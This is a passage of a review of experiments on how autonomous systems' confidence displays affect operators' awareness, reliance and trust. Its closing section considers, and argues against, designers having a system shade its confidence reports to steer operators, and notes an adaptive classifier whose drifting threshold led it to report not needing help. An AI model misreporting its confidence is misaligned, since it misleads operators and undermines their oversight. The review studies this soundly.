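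Cha and colleagues describe a follow-up in which each participant used all four versions of a redesigned display. The version with status, reasoning and projection led to better situation awareness and higher trust than versions with less information. A version that also showed uncertainty did not have these advantages over the simpler displays. Extra symbols that were hard to interpret could explain both results. Cha and colleagues suggest that uncertainty information may help people calibrate their trust, so participants may have been right to trust a robot less once they saw its uncertainty, but that wouldn't explain why their awareness didn't improve.

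### Causes, persuasion and learning

A display that is easy to read may not lead to good decisions, for three reasons. One is that a simple shape hides the cause of a problem. A short bar may mean heavy traffic, a failed camera or an impossible deadline, and each needs a different response. Triangles keep some of this information, because the dispatcher can see which corner has collapsed. Linegang and colleagues' design lets operators expand a red boundary into the weapons, weather and range limits that form it. They showed the design to military experts, who disagreed about it, and reported no experiment.

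Stating the reason for uncertainty in a few words beside a symbol may be enough to help operators. In Army experiments on plans for protecting a base, participants chose between two plans proposed by software. In three of eight trials, they had new information that made the software's second choice the better one. An early display that marked uncertainty only by making symbols translucent had little effect on performance. A later display used hollow circles and stated the reason for the uncertainty in yellow text, and participants who saw this information performed better than those who didn't. The designers had also improved other parts of the layout between the two experiments, so the better performance can't be attributed to the text alone. Knowing the cause may not help operators if they can't act on it, though. In a scheduling study by Cummings and colleagues, described in the 2010 review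 by Chen and colleagues, a picture of potential problems without solutions was no more effective than no picture.

A second objection is that a vivid display can persuade people even when the estimate behind it is wrong. A green icon gives the dispatcher no reason to open the readings that would reveal the error. Suppose she notices 40% of the trucks that need help when she uses tables of numbers. Suppose also that with a glance display she notices 90% of those for which the estimate is right, but only 10% of those for which it is wrong. She then finds more problems with the glance display if the estimate is right for more than 37.5% of the trucks in trouble. If she could find 70% of the problems from the numbers, the estimate would have to be right for more than 75% of those trucks. A glance display therefore offers less benefit and more risk to a good operator who has time to read the numbers.

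Even an accurate confidence estimate can distract operators if it is displayed too prominently. Cummings and colleagues warned that an operator may focus on an overly prominent symbol and miss something more serious. The symbol for a truck that will be five minutes late should not flash as brightly as the symbol for one about to run out of power on a level crossing. Designers can match prominence to consequences only if the software can predict those consequences, which is another reason to prefer estimates based on the operator's goal.

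Finally, operators have to learn what a display means. De Visser and colleagues combined five kinds of evidence about trust and risk in a single icon with several panels, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues object that it has too many combinations to remember, and that two icons with different meanings may look almost the same. An operator who has to recall what the third panel means is using knowledge-based reasoning again. The belt should be easier to learn because a vibration on one side signals something on that side. Driessen cites an earlier experiment in which people worked out a similar signal for themselves within four minutes.

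Colours are quick to learn, but some operators can't tell them apart. Roughly one man in twelve of northern European descent has difficulty distinguishing red from green, the colours at the two ends of Faltaous and colleagues' light strip. Boyce and colleagues screened their participants for colour blindness and found none, so their results don't cover colour-blind operators. A traffic light avoids the problem because the position of the lit lamp means the same thing as its colour. A bar that changes in both colour and length would also avoid it.

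## What confidence displays do under workload and time pressure

Designers intend confidence displays mainly for busy operators, but experiments have had mixed results on whether the displays help them. Pilots who could see an aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its average reliability, but students choosing between unmanned vehicles did no better with confidence labels than without them. The experiments differed in the form of the display, the time available, the participants' other tasks and how much the confidence levels revealed about the advice.

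### Pilots in icing conditions

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and respond to ice building up on their aircraft in flight. Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tail stall, or suddenly lose lift. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

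One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives as 70%. The other group saw a trend display of the aid's confidence in the current case and the previous four.

The pilots with the trend display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the group without the display made twice as many errors on the main task. Its pilots were also more likely to follow bad advice, especially when they had a lot to do.

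In an earlier experiment with an icing aid, Sarter and a colleague found that accurate information helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no aid. Inaccurate information harmed performance much more with command displays, which show the pilot what to do, than with status displays, which show the aircraft's condition.

Some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots always rejected advice that came with low confidence. This sometimes made them reject good advice, but it worked well overall because the aid was right in only 25% of low-confidence cases, compared with 89% of high-confidence ones.

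The experiment provides less evidence about whether the trend display drew attention away from other tasks. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display did not demand extra attention, but Price seems right to object that when everyone misses the failure, the test can't show whether one group had less attention to spare. The display helped pilots make better decisions during a demanding task, but it may still have taken attention away from the panel.

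### Students choosing between vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a series of simulated missions. In each one, the student sent one of two unmanned vehicles to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other.

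The software was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it labeled each recommendation to show whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students, accurately, that the software was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% of the time when "somewhat" confident. The other 64 students saw no labels.

Researchers need two rates to measure how well people use advice: the hit rate, which is the share of correct recommendations a person accepts, and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations they reject. Someone who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100% and a correct-rejection rate of 0%, so neither rate is informative alone. The table applies the average rates of the students who saw labels to a block of 100 missions.

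| Label | Correct advice | Accepted (hits) | Wrong advice | Rejected (correct rejections) | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 | 3 (64%) | 44 of 50 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 | 15 (74%) | 41 of 50 |
| Both | 75 | 67 (89%) | 25 | 18 (72%) | 85 of 100 |

Students without labels had a hit rate of 88% and a correct-rejection rate of 73%, so they chose correctly about 84 times in 100. The labels had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability ratings.

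However, the students did pay attention to the labels. They were more likely to accept advice labeled high-confidence, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their hit rate but lowered their correct-rejection rate. Their sensitivity, a combined measure of how well they told good advice from bad, was about the same for both labels.

Correct decisions took longer in missions with the lower label, averaging 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3 for the higher label. Students also rated their workload as 4.5 instead of 4.2 on a ten-point scale. The delay isn't necessarily a fault, because an operator should spend longer on doubtful advice. Some of it may also have come from rejections, which made up about 36% of the correct decisions with the lower label but only 7% with the higher one. Finding an error may take longer than accepting good advice. Across all missions, the students with labels were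 no slower than those without.

Explaining the advice worked better. Every student completed one block of 100 missions with a basic display and another with a fuller display that showed the software's calculations as bar charts. When it rained, a rain symbol appeared above the bar with the amount added or subtracted, unless the software had not accounted for the rain.

| Students without confidence labels | Basic display | Fuller display |
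|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The fuller display led to about 5 more correct choices per 100 missions, but all of the significant improvement came from accepting good advice. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the charts contained evidence of the error. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low displayed confidence to prompt students to check the charts more closely, making the two kinds of information more useful together, but they found no such effect.

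### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | McGuirl and Sarter | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 instructor pilots | 131 students |
| Form of the confidence report | A trend display | One of two verbal labels |
| Time allowed | The approach set the pace | 25 seconds per mission |
| Other tasks | Flying the aircraft and watching a panel | None |
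| Advice correct at high confidence | 89% | 90% |
| Advice correct at low confidence | 25% | 60% |

The last row probably explains much of the difference. A pilot who can't check advice that is right 25% of the time should reject it, but a student who can't check advice that is right 60% of the time should still accept it, so the lower label in the vehicle task was never enough on its own to change the best decision.

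A simplified version of the icing task, without the real display's third confidence level, "variable", shows how much this could matter. Suppose an aid gives 70 high-confidence and 30 low-confidence recommendations, and they are right at McGuirl and Sarter's rates. A pilot who follows every recommendation is right about 70 times, while one who rejects all the low-confidence advice is right about 85 times, assuming that rejecting bad advice leads to the right action. In 100 vehicle missions, a student who follows every recommendation is right 75 times, but one who rejects every recommendation with the lower label is right only 65 times.

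The students could also check the advice themselves, so the labels had little to add. In practice missions without the software, they chose correctly about 83% of the time, which was already more accurate than the software's advice. A standard signal-detection calculation assumes that people's impressions of good and bad advice follow bell curves. It suggests that students this good at telling good advice from bad would have made only about 1.5 more correct choices in 100 if they had used the labels perfectly. An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss a gain that small.

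The labels also didn't show operators where to look for an error. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels to missions at random, subject to the 90% and 60% rates. A real system's confidence usually falls for a reason, such as a blurred camera image, and an operator who knows the reason can check that first.

Time pressure and workload are another possible explanation, because confidence labels are most useful for deciding what to check when there isn't time to check everything. In 100 vehicle missions, 25 recommendations were wrong, and 20 of those had the lower confidence label. Suppose an operator has time to check only half of the recommendations, and checking always reveals an error. She finds 12 or 13 errors on average if she checks at random, but 20 if she checks the recommendations with the lower label. If she has time to check all 100, she finds all 25 errors with or without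 the labels.

The students didn't much need that kind of help. They took about 11 seconds on average, less than half the time allowed. They also couldn't save time on an easy mission and use it on a doubtful one, because each mission had its own limit. A dispatcher with six trucks can shift her attention between them, so a confidence display might help her more than it helped the students.

Research on alarms gives this explanation some support. Wiczorek and Manzey compared ordinary alarms, which have two states, with graded ones that can also report that a value is "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people did better with the graded alarms while also doing a second task without automation. But nobody has repeated the vehicle experiment with confidence labels and a second task, or with a lower label that means 25%, so the effects of workload and of more informative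 labels are still hard to separate.

The form of the display could matter too, since a trend display gives more information than a single word. But the icing experiment can't show whether the pilots benefited from seeing a graph or from learning when the aid was likely to be wrong. A column of words giving the same confidence levels might have helped them just as much.

### A target seen for one second

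In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave people little chance to check the evidence themselves. Forty-one students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. After each image disappeared, an aid reported 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained a target, using a number and a bar that changed in length and colour. On some trials the aid gave no advice.

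The reports were accurate: images that the aid rated at 75% contained a target 75% of the time. Each student saw 24 clear images and 24 poor ones at each level of confidence. With clear images, they answered as follows:

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target, out of 24 | Average number of times students reported a target | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% |
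| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the student reported one. Spain and Bliss concluded that the students had matched their answers to the aid's confidence, but that high confidence also led to more false alarms. This drawback is smaller than it appears from the rates. At 75% confidence, only 6 of the 24 images had no target, so a rate of 63% means about 4 false alarms. At 25% confidence, 18 images had no target, so the lower rate means about 5 false alarms.

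More seriously, the students did not make the best use of the reports. Reporting targets at the right overall rate does not help much if a person reports them in the wrong images, and the students' figures imply that they were right about 70% of the time at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the images and answered "target" whenever the aid reported 75% and "no target" whenever it reported 25%.

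The description of the aid also affected how students used the same confidence report. Some students read that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores (the "expert" aid), and others read that it was obsolete (the "novice" aid). When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 images with the "expert" aid and 17.8 with the "novice" one. The description made no significant difference when the images were clear. People who can't see the evidence well may rely more on an aid's reputation, even when they already know from its confidence report how often it is right.

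The experiment limited how long people could see the image, but it did not set a short deadline for the answer or add a second task. It is therefore better evidence about missing information than about heavy workload. Price distinguishes tasks that are hard because people lack data, as with a blurred image, from tasks that are hard because people lack the attention to process the data they have. A confidence report adds data, so it can help with the first kind of task. It helps with the second kind only if it saves more attention than it takes to read.

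### Explanations for people with several tasks

Price notes that time limits and workload can lead operators to rely heavily on a system they don't trust. An operator with no time to work out an answer herself may follow the system's advice anyway. A confidence display could correctly lower her trust without changing her behaviour, because she would still have nothing better to act on.

Most of the research on advice under pressure has tested explanations rather than confidence reports. Tatasciore, Loft and others ran two related experiments with the vehicle task, one testing the effect of time pressure and the other the effect of a second task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, explanations improved accuracy in both experiments without slowing decisions or raising workload. But people were again more inclined to agree with the software, and the benefit came more from accepting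 good advice than from rejecting bad advice.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested people who supervised a convoy of three vehicles and watched for targets while a software agent suggested route changes. When people had information only about the current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent, meaning less likely to accept bad suggestions without question. Adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent, and worsened both their performance and the match between their trust and the agent's reliability. In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route, and seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency.

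*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment in which showing operators more information about the automation had a clear drawback. Twenty-four Army aviators managed four subtasks at once on a computer. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. A transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, while an opaque one did not. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand over a task, and in others the software took it over automatically.

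The transparent display raised workload and made the aviators less efficient at multitasking and monitoring the system. They understood the situation and anticipated what would happen next better with the opaque display. The transparent display did not significantly increase trust, which depended more on whether the aviators could choose when to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues recommend an opaque display by default, with explanations available on demand or in particular phases of a mission.

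By contrast, explanations lowered workload in the vehicle experiment, where they served a different purpose. The students had to judge each recommendation, and the charts did some of the calculations for them. The aviators had four subtasks to manage, and the explanation gave them one more thing to look at. An explanation is more likely to save effort when it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do.

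The Army result should make designers of confidence displays cautious, but it is only indirect evidence, because the transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, not how likely it was to succeed. A single confidence bar beside each subtask would be much quicker to read than an explanation, and we can't tell from the experiment whether even a bar would have been too much for operators to take in.

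### Graphics and numbers

Neither the Army experiment nor a newer one tests whether a perceptual format helps busy operators. The Army experiment kept people busy but did not show confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared graphic and numeric confidence but describes no deadline or second task. A test would need to show the same confidence values as a graphic to some people and as numbers to others, keep both groups busy and compare their decisions.

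Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI system ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw the system's confidence in each reply as a coloured traffic light, and the other saw it as a decimal number. The traffic lights were simpler, but participants did not find the task easier with them. They rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with the lights and 27 with the numbers, and the difference was not significant.

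The system's first choice was wrong for two of the ten emails, and the correct reply was second. The better format differed between them:

| Confidence in the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Correct with lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 88% | 66% |

The red light may have steered people away from the correct reply to the first email. The two yellow lights for the second email made its replies look equally likely, which may have encouraged people to read both. The result may therefore depend on where the designers set the colour boundaries. If yellow had begun at 0.20, both emails would have had two yellow lights. The emails also differed in difficulty, so two emails aren't enough to show which format is better.

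Older experiments give little reason to prefer any one format. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge, with help from an aid, whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people used the aid no better when it gave graded reports of its certainty, whether as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. All three formats were numeric, so the experiments did not test a graphic.

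Price came closer to a direct test. Thirty young adults had to identify confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75% from numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words or cartoon faces. They did this task on its own and while playing a block-matching game that required constant attention. The type of display and playing the game both affected how long people took to identify the level. However, the participants did not have to act on the confidence levels.

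In a second study, Price had people use an aid to choose a prescription drug plan from 15 options. The type of confidence display had no effect on their reported trust or their use of the aid, and they did no better with a display than without one. In part of this study, Price deliberately separated the aid's confidence from its reliability, so high confidence did not always mean good advice, and no display format could have made those confidence reports useful.

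These experiments showed one fixed value per decision, but in practice confidence can change faster than an operator can read it. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a head-mounted display for pilots whose aircraft flies a dogfight by itself. The display included the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, and the designers learned that they had to slow the display to a rate people could follow. However, a slower display takes longer to show a sudden drop. If confidence drops suddenly from 90% to 30%, a display that averages the last ten seconds will take five seconds to fall to 60%. A separate alarm for large drops would avoid most of that delay while keeping the ordinary reading steady.

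## Whether confidence reports bring trust into line with ability

An operator supervising several autonomous trucks can receive an accurate, readable confidence report and still rely on the wrong ones. The report might make her trust every truck a little more, including one that is about to fail. In many experiments, a rise in trust counts as a success, but a good test has to show that trust, or at least reliance, falls when the system's ability does.

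### More trust and better-placed trust

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance from under-reliance. Its participants make a decision, see an AI system's recommendation and may then change their minds. The analysis covers only cases where the person and the system disagree at first. The switch rate is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the recommendation. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people adopt, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they don't.

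Suppose an operator making yes-or-no decisions disagrees with her software 100 times, and the software is right in 60 of those cases. She might respond like this:

| | Without confidence reports | With confidence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations adopted, out of 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Wrong recommendations adopted, out of 40 | 10 | 22 |
| Switch rate | 40% | 64% |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 30% |
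| Over-reliance | 25% | 55% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The reports have made her rely on the software far more without improving her decisions. A researcher who measured only the switch rate or her stated trust in the software could easily conclude that the reports had worked.

### Thirty decisions about a truck

The largest test of the machine self-confidence scores used the doughnut truck and its motorcycle gang. The researchers recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw 30 randomly generated delivery problems and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. Depending on their group, they also saw a verbal rating of the likely outcome, a verbal rating of the quality of the truck's planning, both ratings or neither. Sending or cancelling was their only control over the delivery. McGinley and Ahmed explain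 that this kept the task simple for non-experts and limited other influences on trust.

The scoring was the one that McGinley and Ahmed later adopted for their moon rover: 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and −0.25 for declining. If the truck's chance of success is p, sending it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Cancelling always earns −0.25, so sending the truck is better when 2p − 1 is greater than −0.25, which means when p is above 0.375. A report can improve a decision only by showing which side of that line the delivery is on. Two sets of 30 deliveries show how much depends on this:

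| Chances of success | Average score if she sends every truck | Average score if she sends only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for 15 deliveries, 20% for the other 15 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 90% for 15 deliveries, 50% for the other 15 | 12 | 8.25 |

The report is worth 5.25 points to her in the first set. It is worth nothing in the second, even if perfectly calibrated and able to separate the two groups cleanly, because she should send all 30 trucks anyway. It will do harm if she treats "50%" as a reason to cancel.

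The researchers expected the ratings to raise scores, increase reported trust and speed up decisions. According to McGinley and Ahmed, seeing one or both ratings strongly improved scores, had a weaker positive effect on reported trust and barely affected decision time. Israelsen and colleagues report, slightly more narrowly, that people who saw both ratings did significantly better than the other groups.

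Israelsen and colleagues see the small rise in trust as a good sign. The deliveries were hard, so a large rise would have suggested that people were impressed merely by getting a report. This is reasonable, but the trust ratings can't confirm it. Participants gave the ratings in a follow-up survey, so the ratings apply to the truck in general and not to the deliveries on which it was likely to be caught. A small rise could also mean that people hardly thought about the reports when they answered.

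The scores are better evidence of appropriate reliance, because people could gain points only by making better choices about which trucks to send. But a higher total could come from holding back more of the trucks that the gang would have caught or from sending more of those that would have arrived. Only the first would show that reliance fell when it should have.

### Reliance that falls with the report

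Conlon and colleagues measured reliance more directly in their 2022 experiment. They asked 155 people to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. At any moment, a participant could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Debris made the robot swerve at random when it drove itself, and a crater ended the mission. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored, so people couldn't judge the whole route in advance.

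For some tasks, the screen showed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The software chose among five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", after simulating the route 100 times. Other participants saw labels that the software picked at random.

Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Driving a 20-move route by hand without a crash would therefore leave 3 points, while letting the robot drive the whole route would leave, on average, 5 points multiplied by its chance of success. On that route, a participant who was sure of her own driving should let the robot drive only if its chance of success was above 60%.

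To see who was in charge, Conlon and colleagues calculated

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the result is 0.6. A result of −1 means that the participant did all the driving.

People relied on the robot less when it reported low confidence, driving significantly more by hand when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. The robot also crashed less often with genuine reports than with none, although people aborted more missions when they saw reports. Conlon and colleagues call the effect on outcomes moderate and give a Cramér's V (a standard measure of association) of 0.22. However, their test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15, which statisticians usually call small.

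Reported trust, by contrast, rose only slightly with genuine reports, and the increase was not significant. People reported much more trust in a robot that followed its plan than in one that moved at random half the time. That difference was appropriate, but they had watched the robots drive, so it is not evidence that the reports helped.

In Conlon and colleagues' study, people tended to follow the confidence labels whether or not they were accurate. A low genuine label usually meant a difficult route, so people might have taken over anyway once they saw the craters. Random labels had no connection with the route, so when people followed those, the labels themselves must have changed their behaviour. This also means that people did not reliably notice when the labels were worthless during the few tasks they did with them.

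Participants still let the robot drive some of the time after it reported low confidence. Conlon and colleagues suggest studying whether this reflects a bias towards automation. Letting it drive may also have been sensible, since even a poor robot can handle a clear stretch of ground and the participant could take over before the next crater.

*The effect of displaying system confidence information* (Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, 2016) reports a University of Southampton study of whether people would choose to use a system at all. Sixty participants had half an hour to complete up to 30 tasks. They could correct the grammar in a text themselves, or take a text that a software agent had worked on and either review it for wrong letters or accept it unread. Half the participants saw the agent's confidence in each text, on five levels from very low to very high.

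Those who saw it completed a larger share of agent tasks and accepted a larger share unread. Neither effect varied significantly with the way the tasks paid. Each group completed this many agent tasks in total:

| Payment for a correct task | Agent tasks completed without confidence shown | Agent tasks completed with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed £6 for taking part | 50 | 94 |
| 50p for an agent task, 20p for a manual one | 184 | 194 |
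| 20p for an agent task, 50p for a manual one | 28 | 66 |

Under all three payment schemes, the totals were higher with confidence shown, even when a manual task paid more and usually took less time. Showing confidence had no significant effect on what people earned, how long they took or how much of their work was correct. Verame and colleagues recommend showing confidence information to increase the uptake of autonomous systems. Their results support that, but they are not evidence that people used the agent better.

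On average, 85% of the tasks that participants accepted unread had high or very high confidence. People were therefore choosing where to skip the review, which is one clear sign of appropriate reliance. However, 13 of the 30 people who saw the confidence levels did not take them as a guide to the agent's ability, even though the levels were reliable. One reason to prefer behaviour to self-report is that some participants denied in interviews that money had influenced them, although payment strongly affected which tasks people chose.

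*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI system when it was right and when it was wrong. After people saw the system's confidence levels, they agreed with it more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong. This is closer to the ideal than the result of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, where a high-confidence label made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

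### A classifier that asks for help

A system can also act on its confidence by asking for help. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, using software that sorted photographs into ten classes. One version used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a second neural network to estimate whether the label was correct, trained with a target of 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones. Both versions labelled 80% of the photographs correctly.

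For each of 50 images, the screen displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. She then saw the classifier's own label and its confidence, and rated her trust from 0 to 100. Eight people worked with both versions in a first round of the experiment:

| Average per 50 images | Confidence from label probability | Confidence from the second network |
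|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of the final labels | 90% | 95% |

Each set contained about ten classifier errors. Participants let through almost half of them with the first version and about a quarter with the second. This accounts for the whole gain in accuracy, because participants who took over needlessly wasted effort but rarely chose a wrong label. With the second version, participants relied on the classifier less when it was wrong and more when it was right, as appropriate reliance requires.

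Trust was 34% higher with the better self-assessment in this round and 52% higher in a second round with eight more people. Reliance and accuracy also improved again in the second round. Warmsley and colleagues summarise the results as about 40% more trust and 5% better team performance.

Some of this increase in trust was reasonable even though both classifiers were equally accurate, because a classifier that asks for help at the right moments is more useful than one that doesn't. It is harder to say how much of it was. Warmsley and colleagues call the rise a by-product of calibration and warn against inflating trust, but they did not include a weaker classifier to see whether trust would fall. Participants also rated their trust over the whole session, with their earlier ratings on the screen, so one bad image was unlikely to lower the ratings sharply.

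The study had only 16 participants, all of them engineers and scientists at the researchers' own company who had experience with AI. The researchers have applied for a patent on the system. Participants saw the confidence figure only after deciding whether to help, so reliance improved because of the requests for help and not directly because of a confidence display. An operator may find such a request easier to act on than a percentage, as with the bin-picking robot that calls a remote operator.

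Warmsley and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing people an image classifier's label probability did not increase their trust. They suggest that the probability was too poor a measure of whether the label was right. If so, the accuracy of the confidence estimate matters at least as much as whether operators see it.

### When the reported confidence is wrong

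In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Each person answered, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but the researchers set its average confidence to 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

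| Average confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the system's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Improvement in accuracy after seeing the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in reported confidence, in either direction, reduced the benefit people got from the advice by about 40% or more. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one recognised that it was overconfident. Reported trust did not differ significantly among the three groups, even though their behaviour did. In Dzindolet's experiment, by contrast, trust changed and behaviour didn't, so researchers can't safely use either as a substitute for the other.

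In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the system was over- or underconfident, and gave them feedback on every answer. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem. People misused the overconfident system less, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

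People had good reason to lose trust in the confidence scores, but they also lost trust in the system's answers, which were as accurate as before. This was clearest in the underconfident group. They had learned that the system was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested, yet their average trust in its overall ability was 4.3, compared with 4.9 for people in the first experiment who had received no such help. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity, because they did not separate the system's ability to do the task from its ability to estimate its own accuracy.

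With enough feedback, people can learn to correct a biased report. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people predicted over 50 trials whether an AI system was right. The system supposedly judged which colour of moving dot was more common, but the colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from its stated confidence and the feedback after each trial. For some participants, high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong.

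| The system's confidence | Correct predictions, first ten trials | Correct predictions, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If c is the confidence on the screen and v is the chance the person gives the system of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

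Here b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. After each trial, she compares v with what happened and adjusts b and w. At the start, their average values imply that people read a report of 60% as about 71% and 80% as about 83%. By the end, people with the overconfident system read 60% as about 32% and 80% as about 88%. They had become more sceptical in general and more sensitive to differences in confidence.

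People found reversed confidence much harder to use. In that group, 44% of people were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The model suggests that these people had almost stopped responding to the confidence figure, while successful learners interpreted it in reverse.

The results are encouraging for systems that are consistently too confident or too cautious, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Feedback was immediate, participants had no other tasks, and the confidence figure separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer could have predicted correctly 97% of the time. But a dispatcher may wait an hour to learn how a delivery ended, and if she cancels it, she never learns whether it would have succeeded. She will discover that a truck is overconfident when it fails, but she may go on distrusting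 an underconfident one because she rarely lets it drive.

A wrong report can also affect the operator's judgement of her own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI system's confidence. This can help when an overconfident person works with a less confident system. But suppose a dispatcher succeeds in 60% of remote takeovers and believes her rate is 70%. If trucks report 90% all day and her estimate rises to 75%, it will be even less accurate. When a truck later reports 65%, she will take over, although the truck is more likely to succeed.

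### Whether a machine may shade its report

If people misread accurate reports, a designer might be tempted to adjust the reports, a possibility that Ahmed and colleagues record from the 2015 symposium. This could help with a single decision. Suppose a dispatcher works under the scoring rules of the truck experiment and cancels every delivery with less than a 50% chance of success, although sending the truck is the better choice whenever the chance is above 37.5%. If the software honestly reports a 45% chance, she cancels and loses 0.25 points. If it reports 55% instead, she sends the truck and loses only 0.1 points on average.

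But the false figure helps only with a particular mistake and particular penalties. If the cargo becomes more valuable, so that a capture loses 1.5 points, the break-even point rises to 50% and her old rule becomes correct. With the shaded report, she still sends the truck and loses 0.375 points on average, when cancelling would have lost 0.25. She may also learn to discount the reports, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and then the designer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. An honest display could solve the original problem by showing the 45% next to a line at 37.5%, with a recommendation to send the truck.

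Correcting a biased estimate is different from shading it. If a truck's records show that deliveries it rates at 80% succeed 70% of the time, the software should display 70%. That would also avoid the problem in Li and colleagues' second experiment, where people who learned about a bias lost trust in good answers too. The operator's manager or an auditor should still be able to see that somebody corrected the estimate.

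Some systems that adapt to the operator are harder to classify. In the first round of Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, the classifier started by asking for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five points each time the participant ignored a request and rose by five each time the participant stepped in without one. After five ignored requests and no unrequested help, the threshold would be 25%. An image with 30% confidence would then produce the message "I Do Not Need Assistance", although the instructions had told participants that the machine would ask when it thought its label could be wrong. In the second round, whether the classifier asked depended partly on a prediction of the participant's trust.

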